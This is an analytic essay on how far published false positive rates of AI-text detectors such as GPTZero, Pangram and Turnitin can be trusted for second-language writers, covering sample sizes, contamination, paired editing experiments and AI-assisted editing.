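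An institution that wants to know how often a detector will wrongly flag its own L2 students may not need to know why error rates differ between groups. It needs a false positive rate measured on similar students doing similar assignments, at the threshold it will use. A rate from TOEFL candidates or journal authors is a poor substitute. To find the cause of the difference, a researcher would have to change the wording or the writing conditions while keeping the author the same, which a comparison between different people cannot do.

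## What near-zero false positive figures establish

Detection companies now publish false positive rates for L2 writers, and most are close to zero. If these rates hold for a university's own students, the large gap that Liang and colleagues found in 2023 no longer affects these products. Whether the rates hold depends on how many texts each company tested, where the texts came from and which ones it left out.

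### The companies' own figures

GPTZero, whose detector was one of the seven in the 2023 study, reported in November 2026 that version 5.0 flagged none of that study's 91 TOEFL essays. It also reported no flags on 10,402 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of argumentative writing by American pupils, including 914 essays by English language learners and 1,172 by pupils with disabilities. The company then tested the detector on texts of at least 300 words from five more collections and found no false positives among 13,461 texts by second-language writers.

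*How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.032% of 25,021 learner texts from four public collections. That works out at eight texts, of which seven came from PELIC (student writing from the University of Pittsburgh), one from ICNALE, and none from ELLIPSE or the TOEFL essays. Emi, who co-founded Pangram, describes this as not significantly higher than the detector's general rate of 0.01%, but at that rate a sample of this size would produce 2.5 wrong flags on average, and eight or more only about 0.4% of the time. Pangram may therefore wrongly flag learners' texts about three times as often as other texts, though both rates are tiny. The evidence would be weaker if several of the eight texts came from the same student.

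Three companies have published false positive rates for texts of at least 300 words from ICNALE, PELIC and ASAP, a collection of American school essays. GPTZero flagged none of 5,527 texts by L2 writers and none of 4,097 by native speakers. For L2 and native writers respectively, Pangram's rates are 0.02% and 0.00%, and Turnitin's, from October 2023, are 1.4% and 1.3%. GPTZero advertises that it alone had no errors in either group, but if Pangram's sample was about as large, 0.02% is a single text. Turnitin says its results show no statistically significant bias. With groups the size of GPTZero's, however, the margin of error on Turnitin's gap would be about half a percentage point, so the L2 rate could be as much as 0.6 points higher than the native one.

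*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a false negative rate of 0.34% for the newer Pangram 4. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) traces the false positive rate to a million samples of English web text and quotes a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050% from the company's documentation. Forty-one errors in a million would give a slightly wider interval, from 0.0029% to 0.0056%. The sample is by far the largest behind any of the figures, but an auditor can learn little from it about L2 writers because nobody recorded who wrote the web pages.

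A detector's false positive rate also depends heavily on the kind of text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists rates for Pangram 4's predecessor of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram 4 makes one-fourteenth as many false positives as its predecessor. That implies a rate of about 0.06% for the older model on web text, three times its rate on academic writing.

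### What zero errors can rule out

A clean result doesn't mean that the true false positive rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share F of a group's texts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of n texts is (1 − F)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of F at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, and so F ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − F is close to −F when F is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.3% for 0 flags in 91 essays, 0.33% for 0 in 914, and 0.03% for 0 in 10,402.

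The result on the TOEFL essays therefore rules out a false positive rate anywhere near the 61% average reported in 2023, but it can't distinguish a detector that flags one L2 essay in 50 from one that flags one in 50,000. Emi makes the same point about his own company's clean result. A single error among 91 essays would give a rate of 1.1%, so the set is too small to distinguish between detectors whose true rates are below 1%.

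The limit for the 914 ELL essays is more informative, but a rate of 0.33% could still cause harm. At that rate, an honest pupil who submitted 40 essays would have a 12% chance of at least one wrong flag. The much lower limit for all 10,402 essays doesn't rule this out. It corresponds to an expected three wrong flags in the whole sample, and if all three were on ELL essays, the rate for that group would again be 0.33%.

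Zero flags in both groups also don't show that the groups face equal risks. Suppose GPTZero's true rate were 0.1% for ELLs and 0.01% for everyone else, a tenfold difference. A test of the 914 ELL essays and the 8,984 essays by other pupils would still produce no flags about one time in six.

When a test does produce errors, the auditor replaces the 3 with a larger number: 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 14.4 for eight. These limits put the whole 5% risk on one side, so they are a little lower than the top of an ordinary 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

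### Tests by outsiders

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews. With every threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. The open-source detector, a RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95%.

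They also report rates by genre, but they chose each genre's threshold separately, using the test passages themselves. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A university must choose a threshold before it knows which texts are AI-written, so its error rates would probably be higher than these.

The same problem affects the policy cap. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only detector that could meet a cap of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text. In 1,992 passages, that cap allows nine wrong flags, and a detector with nine could have a true rate as high as 0.8%. With a cap of 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. But that cap allows no wrong flags in a sample this small, and even with none, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, fifteen times the cap. An institution that sets a very low cap needs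 a sample large enough to show whether the detector meets it.

GPTZero disputes its 0.71% figure, saying that Jabarian and Imas misread the product's output. They used an average of the scores for individual sentences, but the company intends customers to use the verdict on the whole document. In the company's rerun, GPTZero and Pangram each wrongly flagged one passage. The rerun also used a version of GPTZero from December 2025, four months after the original paper, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the document verdict rather than from a better detector.

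In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested AI-text detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the most precise outside test of Pangram on academic writing. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, a false positive rate of 0.02% (exact 95% interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). This low rate came with a much higher false negative rate, between 6.5% and 79.8% for abstracts that language models had rewritten, depending on the model.

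No outsider had tested Pangram 4 when Kharisma reviewed it in August 2026, but two groups have since done so. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.00% for version 4.1 on documents that people wrote unaided. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, version 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 early web pages. That result puts the upper limit on the false positive rate at 0.03%, which is compatible with the company's figure of 0.0041% but far from confirming it. Kharisma calculates that confirming it would take about 73,000 human texts without a single error.

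| Texts | Tested by | Detector | Wrong flags | 95% upper limit | L2 writers identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays | Company | GPTZero 5.0 | 0 of 91 | 3.3% | Yes |
| ELL school essays | Company | GPTZero 5.0 | 0 of 914 | 0.33% | Yes |
| L2 texts of 300+ words | Company | GPTZero 5.0 | 0 of 13,461 | 0.02% | Yes |
| Learner texts | Company | Pangram | 8 of 25,021 | 0.06% | Yes |
| Novels, news, reviews and others | Outsiders | Pangram | 0 of 1,992 | 0.15% | No |
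| Well-known authors | Outsiders | Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero | 0 of 495 each | 0.6% | No |
| Journal abstracts | Outsiders | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 0.09% | No |
| Web pages | Outsiders | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 0.03% | No |

Every large sample of identified L2 writers in the table comes from a company testing its own product, and none of the outside testers recorded the writers' first language. Kharisma does describe an outside test at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel that included 40 long papers by L2 writers. Pangram, Turnitin and Copyleaks flagged none of the human-written papers, but a sample of 40 is only large enough to rule out false positive rates above 7.5%. The admissions study by Isley and colleagues is closer to what an auditor needs because it compared international with domestic applicants, although some international applicants are native English speakers.

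### How many essays a comparison needs

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of L2 writers' essays and 0.1% of native speakers'. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% standard, an auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

human-written essays in each group. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values that correspond to the 5% standard and the 80% chance. With rates of 0.005 and 0.001, n comes to about 2,900. The formula is optimistic when flags are this rare, and a standard correction for small counts raises the number to about 3,400. Even then, the auditor would expect only 17 flags on L2 essays and three or four on the others.

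When both false positive rates are ten times lower, the sample needed to tell them apart is about ten times larger. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.01% takes some 29,000 essays per group before the correction. GPTZero's comparison of 5,527 texts by second-language writers with 4,097 by native writers was large enough to detect a difference between 0.5% and 0.1%, but far too small to detect one between 0.05% and 0.01%.

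Checking one group against a fixed limit takes fewer essays. If a detector flags none of 600 L2 essays, the auditor can conclude by the rule of three that its false positive rate is below 0.5%. But a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would fail this test 45% of the time by flagging at least one essay. With 1,260 essays, the auditor can allow up to two flags and still reach the same conclusion, and the same detector would pass 87% of the time.

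### Several essays by one writer

These calculations count each essay as separate evidence, which overstates the evidence if a detector tends to flag the same people repeatedly. Epoch AI took five passages from each author and acknowledges that they are not fully independent. If a detector flagged everything by 2% of writers and nothing by anyone else, a sample of 99 authors would include none of those writers about 14% of the time, while a sample of 495 different authors would miss them all about once in 22,000 attempts.

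Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If each writer contributes m texts and the correlation between the verdicts on one writer's texts is ρ, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ between a detector's verdicts on the same author's passages is 0.25, Epoch AI's 495 passages carry as much information as about 250 independent ones, and the upper limit on the false positive rate doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. If the detector always gave the same verdict on all five of an author's passages, the test would be equivalent to one with 99 independent passages, and the limit would be 3%. An auditor can't estimate ρ from a test with no flags. GPTZero's nearly independent errors on the admissions essays suggest a low ρ, but other detectors may differ.

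The same caution applies to learner collections such as ICNALE, whose 5,600 texts come from about 2,800 people who wrote two essays each. When money or time limits an audit, one essay from each of 1,000 students gives a better estimate of the group's rate than ten essays from each of 100.

### Essays the developer may have seen

The 91 TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so any developer can train on them. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, warn in their documentation that outsiders should not trust a public benchmark as a current measure, because developers can "trivially" train on it. They then report 100% accuracy on the TOEFL essays. Emi states that Pangram kept all four of its learner collections out of training. GPTZero says this about the PERSUADE essays but not about the TOEFL essays or the other five collections.

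A developer can also fit a product to a test without training on it. If a company checks each new version against the same 91 essays and releases only versions that pass, a clean result on those essays is almost inevitable. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, describes a similar release process. Pangram's staff keep sets of texts that earlier versions wrongly flagged, and a new version should not do worse on them. This is sensible engineering, but results on those texts can't be used to estimate the error rate on other texts.

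Holding essays back from training prevents memorisation, but they still come from the same source as the training material. Emi describes an early Pangram model that did very well on held-out Wikipedia articles but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The human-written articles in the dataset had oddly formatted pronunciation symbols, and the model had learned to treat that formatting as a sign of human authorship. The held-out articles contained the same clue. The non-breaking spaces in the Czech children's essays produced a similarly misleading result.

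GPTZero was tested on 10,402 PERSUADE essays held out from a collection on which it was trained. If the detector learned to recognise a feature specific to that collection, such as the way its essays were transcribed, it could pass every held-out essay and still flag an ELL pupil's essay from another source. There is no evidence that this happened, but the test could not have revealed it.

GPTZero also uses a separate classifier to predict whether an L2 writer produced a text, and gives this prediction to the detector. Such a classifier can probably recognise essays from learner collections easily, but may have more trouble with a fluent L2 student's laboratory report. A detector could also avoid wrongly flagging learner writing by rarely flagging any text that resembles it, including AI text. Neither GPTZero nor Emi reports how often the detectors miss AI text in a learner's style, so their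 L2 figures can't rule this out.

Unpublished writing avoids most of these problems. For Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* (2024), reporters used a public records request to obtain 500 application essays that Texas A&M University had received in the summer of 2022. GPTZero and Copyleaks, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of them. Both products have changed since, so this result doesn't contradict GPTZero's figures for 2026. A university could repeat the test with its current detector on essays from its own archive, and its records may show which writers were L2 students.

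### Short and altered texts

Turnitin evaluated 800,000 documents and found a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false positive rate on submissions of fewer than 300 words. It then raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it counts a document's opening and closing sentences, where false positives were more common. The new minimum matters for group comparisons because Turnitin's only significant gap between native and L2 writers was in texts under 300 words.

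A test restricted to texts of at least 300 words matches how Turnitin works, since it does not score anything shorter, but Pangram 4 accepts texts of 50 words. The restriction also excludes much learner writing. Emi's unrestricted test used 21,023 texts from ICNALE and PELIC, while GPTZero found only 5,527 L2 texts of 300 words or more in those two collections and ASAP combined. If both companies used the same releases, the restriction removed roughly three-quarters of the learner texts, and probably a larger share of those by weaker writers, who tend to write less.

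Pangram made eight errors on the 25,021 texts in the unrestricted collections, which suggests that it works well on shorter learner essays. The results on *PNAS* abstracts are also encouraging, because the journal limits abstracts to 250 words. However, false positive rates rise on very short texts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on genre, although they had only about 160 such passages.

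*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each length of text, with no verdict when the evidence is weak. It reports that a single threshold produced very different false positive rates on different collections of text. It did not study non-native writers, and recommends calibrating and testing separately for them.

L2 students also use translation tools and chatbots, and the near-zero figures mostly exclude text written with their help. Masrour and colleagues list a false positive rate of 0.17% for Pangram on human academic writing that has passed through Google Translate, several times its rate for other academic writing. That figure comes from one error in 600 texts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. Pangram acknowledged a slight rise in such errors when it released the model. Light editing with a chatbot makes a much larger difference. *Why AI Detection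 Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%.

### Labels and versions

Several detectors can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. This label is an error when a person wrote the text alone, and both Epoch AI and GPTZero, in its rerun, counted it as one. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero gave the label to any of Epoch AI's human passages.

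On real application essays from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found very low false positive rates for both GPTZero and Pangram when they counted only the label "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted verdicts at any confidence level. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. An admissions officer who treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion therefore can't rely on a rate that covers only the "AI" label.

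Published rates also go out of date quickly. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, version 3.3.1 on 15 May and version 3.3.2 on 18 May. The company estimated that the last update changed fewer than 3% of predictions. Even a change that small can matter, because an update that newly flagged 0.1% of human texts would raise a false positive rate of 0.02% to 0.12%. Pangram retired version 3.3.2, which both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, on 30 September 2026. According to Kharisma, customers whose software did not specify a version moved from Pangram 3 to Pangram 4 after that date. GPTZero's website and programming interface always use the latest version.

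Sometimes a reader can't tell which version of a detector a figure describes. Emi's post on learner writing is dated April 2025, but GPTZero cites it as a post from May 2026, and Emi doesn't name a version. To interpret a flag later, a university needs a record of its date and the detector version that produced it.

### Where the 2023 finding still applies

The 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero do not have a 61% false positive rate for L2 writers. Contamination could explain the clean results on the TOEFL essays, but it is unlikely to explain all the evidence, because Pangram's learner collections were outside its training data and the admissions essays were never public. If either detector still wrongly flagged most L2 writing, even a few dozen new essays would reveal it.

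It is still unclear whether these products treat the two groups equally. Pangram's own data suggest a false positive rate of about 0.03% for learners, against 0.01% overall. The rate for learners is three times as high, which amounts to two extra wrong flags for every 10,000 honest essays. A university might reasonably accept that difference if the rates hold for its students and it doesn't treat "mixed" verdicts as accusations.

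Turnitin's published figures show little or no gap between groups, but a much higher risk for everyone. At a false positive rate of 1.4%, an L2 student who submitted 40 essays written without AI would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong flag if errors were independent. The figures date from 2023, so they may overstate the current risk.

The 2023 warning still applies to many open-source and free detectors. The RoBERTa model that flagged 95% of the passages in Jabarian and Imas's test is the same type as one Liang and colleagues used. Basu and colleagues and Pratama also found high false positive rates for Desklib at its default threshold and for the online tools ZeroGPT and DetectGPT. Of these three, only Desklib showed a clear gap against L2 writers. A commercial product's low error rates don't apply when a teacher pastes an essay into a free website instead.

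## Experiments that change the wording and keep the author

Revising a text and scoring both versions keeps the author's age, first language and assignment the same, so they can't explain a difference in the detector's results. All three differed between the groups in the TOEFL study. With this design, auditors don't need to measure them or choose matching variables.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an editor revises 500 human-written essays, and a detector flags 25 of them before the revision and 15 after it. If these figures came from two separate sets of 500 essays, the test statistic would be 2.6, below the usual cut-off of 3.84. With pairs, the auditor can see which essays changed verdict. If 12 lost their flag and 2 gained one, McNemar's test compares only those two numbers:

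χ² = (12 − 2)² / (12 + 2) = 7.1.

Essays with the same verdict both times drop out of the calculation, and most of the variation between authors drops out with them.

A paired experiment measures only how an edit changes a detector's verdict, not the gap in error rates between L2 writers and native speakers. Correcting the grammar in an L2 writer's essay does not turn it into the essay a native speaker would have written. Edits also tend to change vocabulary, sentence structure and errors together, so the experiment may show that wording matters without showing which part of it matters.

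### Manuscripts before and after a human editor

Park and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, using the records of Wordvice, an English-language editing company. They compared 135,389 documents by non-native speakers with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. About half were academic manuscripts, and more than a third were for admissions applications. In the median document, editors added and deleted text totalling 17.5% of the original's length.

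The 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 are the most informative because nearly all predate ChatGPT. The table shows results for 8 of the 13 detectors.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
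| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When a native speaker corrected the L2 writers' English, MAGE's flag rate fell by more than half, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose by a quarter. If detectors flagged these writers simply because their English sounds foreign, the corrections should have lowered every rate that was not already near zero. Paying for proofreading would have raised or lowered an honest author's risk of being flagged, depending on the detector.

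A likely reason for the increases is that Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ use a language model's probabilities, and correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable. The editors did little to enrich the vocabulary, and the share of distinct words in a sample of 6,000 documents rose only from 40.7% to 41.2%. In the 2023 TOEFL study, where ChatGPT supplied more native-sounding words, the share of essays flagged fell sharply. Improving the English can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on whether it removes errors or adds variety.

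The effect also grew with the amount of editing. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in score changes for any detector. Park and colleagues note that, with so many pairs, even trivial shifts are statistically significant, but they count 7 of the 13 detectors as having score shifts large enough to matter in practice.

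MAGE seems to penalise weak English. It flagged 25.3% of the originals that were later heavily edited, compared with 19.2% of all originals. The share of unedited documents it flagged fell by about half after 2022, when some authors had presumably started polishing their drafts with chatbots. A detector that recognised machine text would have flagged more of those drafts, although a change in the company's customers may also have contributed to the fall.

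The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of figures for 2018–2022. In the second set, MAGE's rate falls from 21.9% to 8.9%. Both sets show the same direction of change for MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT, but for another detector, DiVeye, editing raises the rate in one set and lowers it in the other.

### What the 0% and the 100% mean

Park and colleagues used formulas to rescale each detector's output, then applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them without tuning it to any detector. The extreme rates therefore partly reflect where 0.5 fell on each detector's rescaled output.

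For the log-likelihood method, a score of 0.5 corresponds to an average natural log-probability of −5 per token, or a perplexity of e⁵ ≈ 148. The average manuscript scored 0.981, which implies a perplexity of about 21. A threshold of 148 flags nearly all competent prose, so the 99.8% rate is almost no guide to how the method would perform at a sensible threshold.

The 0.0% for Binoculars is even harder to interpret. In Binoculars, a low ratio is a sign of machine text, but the printed formula gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. If Park and colleagues ran the formula as printed, they flagged only texts with a ratio above 1, which are the most human by Binoculars' own measure. The method's developers flag texts with a ratio below 0.901, and the average score of 0.384 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.905, just above that threshold. Binoculars might therefore have flagged a large share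 of these manuscripts at the developers' threshold, if both teams used the same pair of language models.

So the range of flag rates from 0% to 100% is poor evidence of how much detectors disagree about L2 writing. The changes after editing are better evidence, but the change in flag rate also depends on the threshold. Park and colleagues describe the changes as independent of the threshold, which is true only of the change in average score. Log-rank already flagged every original, so editing could not raise its flag rate however much it changed the scores.

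The study included no native speakers. Editing might have changed their flag rates just as much, in which case the results would show a sensitivity to editing unrelated to second-language writing. The study also included no AI-written texts, so MAGE's lower flag rate after editing could mean that it classified polished prose more accurately or only that it flagged all polished prose less often, including a chatbot's.

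One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the data. Wordvice benefits if universities distrust flags on edited manuscripts. The assurance that its editors did not use AI to rewrite sentences rests on company policy, though this matters little for documents from before ChatGPT. The mixed results count somewhat against a slanted analysis, since a finding that professional editing raises the risk of a flag could discourage customers.

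### Changing the assignment

The wording of a text also depends on what the writer was asked to produce. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Stanislav Kirichenko, an independent researcher, tested this by keeping the writer the same and changing the brief. Four language models each wrote Russian texts on 45 tasks under three briefs: one neutral, one with strict editorial requirements, and one that told the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. Each model wrote two versions for every task and brief, and one text is missing, so there were 1,079 texts in total.

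Kirichenko scored the texts in four ways. A fixed-weight style index and a language-model judge following a rubric each gave a score from 0 to 100. A trained classifier gave the probability that a text was machine-made, and an open Russian language model measured log-perplexity, which is higher for less machine-like text.

| Brief, compared with the neutral one | Style index | Classifier | Log-perplexity | Judge |
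|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid machine-like features | −1.77 | −0.094 | +0.114 | +0.52 |
| Strict editorial requirements | +3.28 | +0.052 | +0.013 | +0.51 |

The instruction to avoid machine-like features made texts score as less machine-like on three measures but slightly more machine-like on the judge. All four effects were statistically significant. The strict brief made texts score as more machine-like on the index and the classifier, but its effects on the other two measures were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

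These effects are small, and the classifier's come from only 15 of the 45 tasks. Some of the effects also come from layout. When Kirichenko removed features such as headings and lists from the index, both of the index's effects changed direction, although the classifier's response to the strict brief remained. In one text, deleting the bold markers changed no words, but the software then treated some former headings as ordinary prose. The classifier's probability that a machine had written the text fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23.

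Machines wrote every text in this comparison, so none of the scores is a false positive. The experiment shows that such measures vary with the assignment even when the writer stays the same, but not that people's writing shifts in the same way under a strict brief.

Kirichenko's separate collection of 803 human texts from before 2022 offers a little evidence about people. Across the classifier's tests, the median false positive rate was 6.6% for formal scientific prose and 1.3% for news. But every formal text in the collection was scientific, so these results can't separate the effect of formal language from that of genre.

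### Could writing conditions explain part of a group gap?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 6% of essays written to a rigid template and 1% of freely written ones, whoever the author is. If L2 writers use a template for 70% of their essays and native speakers for 20%, the detector flags 4.5% of honest L2 essays and 2.0% of honest native ones. L2 writers face more than twice the risk because they use templates more often, even though the detector does not respond to second-language English itself.

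In *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026) treat L2 academic prose as a distinct register whose set phrases and steady formality make it predictable. Their evidence is one author's manuscripts, which detectors had repeatedly flagged. Two simulated detectors flagged 62% and 38% of the sample. The study had no other writers for comparison, so the cause of the flags could equally be that author's field or personal habits.

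A direct test would have L2 writers and native speakers each write one essay to a template and another freely. If the groups' false positive rates matched within each kind of essay, the writing conditions would account for the gap. If L2 writers' rate were still higher in both kinds, their language would have to play some part. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found no study that had isolated the effect of writing conditions in this way, so their role in the gap remains a hypothesis.

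The cause of the false flags matters because the remedies differ. A university can loosen a rigid assignment, but L2 writers can't easily change how they write in a second language. The flags would still be wrong if templates explained them, and if language courses teach L2 students to rely on templates, the templates are part of how the disadvantage arises.

### When a language model does the editing

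Many people now use chatbots to edit their writing. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change the user's own text. Paired experiments can measure how detectors treat the edited text.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to refine each abstract, and separately to write a new one from the article. The table gives the share of texts that each detector scored at 0.5 or higher.

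| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–2015 | GPTZero, 2013–2015 | Pangram, 2023–2025 | GPTZero, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written by AI | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The older abstracts give a more reliable comparison because some recent authors may have used AI before publication. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older originals but about 197 of their refined versions, so the AI edit caused all of those flags.

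Gemini's "light editing" was heavier than the term suggests. The prompt asked it to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, and did not limit it to grammar. The figures therefore probably overstate the risk to someone who only corrects spelling. Karr and colleagues also discuss translation and multilingual writers, but did not study either.

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tried to control how much a model changed each text. They took 300 human texts written before language models were widely used and asked five models to polish them to four degrees, starting with "extremely minor". After extremely minor edits by Llama-2-7B, a small and already old model, Pangram flagged 42.6% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 64.7%. On unedited texts, most of the study's 12 detectors had false positive rates between 1% and 8%.

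On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor edits by Llama-2, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer models. A student who used an old free tool could therefore be accused when a classmate who asked a better one for the same help was not.

An older model may also be more likely to change what the author said. Saha and Feizi told every model to preserve the meaning, then discarded versions that scored too low on similarity to the original. Across the four degrees of polish, they discarded 456 of Llama-2's 1,200 versions but only 48 of GPT-4o's.

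### Is a flag on edited writing a false positive?

Flagging a text that a person wrote alone is an error. If a language model has edited the text, the person may or may not have broken a rule, so an auditor needs to know what editing the rule allows before counting errors.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 essays, students wrote 6,000 without AI, drafted 3,000 that AI then refined, and had AI write the other 1,000. If Pangram flagged these essays at the same rates as the older abstracts, it would flag none of the unaided essays, 1,932 of the refined ones and 974 of the AI-written ones.

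| | AI editing forbidden | AI editing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,906 | 974 |
| Wrong flags | 0 | 1,932 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 21.5% |
| False negative rate | 27.4% | 2.6% |
| Flags that are right | 100% | 33.5% |

Both columns use the same essays, detector and flags. Under the ban, the detector flags no innocent students but misses more than a quarter of the guilty ones. If the university allows editing, two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

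The flag is also weak evidence of whether a student had AI write the text or refine it. Pangram flagged the newly written abstracts only 1.5 times as often as the refined ones, and GPTZero 2.2 times as often. If a teacher already knows that a student used AI and thinks the two uses equally likely, a Pangram flag raises the probability that AI wrote the essay from 50% to 60%.

A university can try to set the threshold to match its rule. Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram, did this for an earlier version of Pangram, using a collection of human, AI-edited and AI-written texts. The best threshold for separating human texts from AI-edited and AI-written ones was 0.001, with an accuracy of 80.7%. The best threshold for separating AI-written texts from the rest was 0.998, with an accuracy of 92.3%. Smaller adjustments may make little difference. When Karr and colleagues raised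 the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts, the share of refined versions that Pangram flagged fell only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

Thai and colleagues' own detector, EditLens, instead estimates how much AI has changed a text. It classified at least about 94% of the texts correctly under either rule. *MixDetect* (2026) presents another such tool and tests it on human texts before and after nine kinds of editing by Grammarly, from correction to summarising. The estimate was higher for the edited version in 99.5% of the pairs.

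These tools suit rules that limit how much AI may change, but many rules depend on the kind of help. Caltech's *Ethical Use of AI*, its guidance for applicants, permits AI checks of grammar and spelling but lists translating an essay from another language as unethical. Northwestern makes the same distinction. Some journal articles, however, openly declare AI translation. *Patterns and Purposes* (2025), a study of these declarations, quotes authors who used DeepL to translate parts of their manuscript from German into English.

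A flag on a machine-translated passage would thus be correct for a Caltech application and wrong for a journal that accepts declared translation. Caltech's rule also affects the groups differently even when no detector is used, because only people who write in another language have a use for translation.

### L2 writers and permitted help

Even if a detector treats both groups identically, L2 writers face more wrong flags if they use permitted AI help more often. Let h be the share of honest writers in a group who use such help, E the rate at which the detector flags their texts, and U its rate for unaided texts. The group's false positive rate is

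hE + (1 − h)U,

and the gap between two groups with the same E and U is

(h₁ − h₂)(E − U).

Suppose 40% of honest L2 writers and 15% of honest native speakers have AI refine their essays, as the rules allow. At Pangram's rates for the older abstracts, the detector wrongly flags 25.8% of the L2 writers and 9.7% of the native speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points. At GPTZero's rates, the gap is 9 points. Among writers who used the same help, there would be no gap, because the detector, as designed, responds to AI wording regardless of who submits the text.

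The evidence that L2 writers use more AI help is fairly consistent, but much of it is indirect. In *Patterns and Purposes*, non-native speakers made 112 of 135 declarations of AI use (83%), and only they reported using DeepL. That percentage means little without the share of non-native speakers among all the journals' authors, and people who declare AI use may differ from those who use it without declaring it. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lin and Zhu that found significantly more AI-assisted writing among non-native speakers.

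The largest sample is 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, which Evanko and Di Natale ran through a detector in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts in 2024, and authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI. False positives can't explain much of this, because the detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT. But it could not distinguish AI writing from AI translation or editing, so an unknown share of the extra flags on authors in other countries reflects help that a journal might allow.

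Before peer review, editors also rejected papers with AI text substantially more often, wherever the authors worked. This doesn't show that editors penalised the AI use, since people who write weaker papers may rely on AI more.

The near-zero false positive rates that detection companies publish for L2 writers are estimates of U, and a university that permits AI help also needs to know E. It can measure E by taking essays written before ChatGPT, editing them with the tools and instructions it allows, and running the original and edited versions through its detector. It should test translation separately, using essays that students first wrote in another language.

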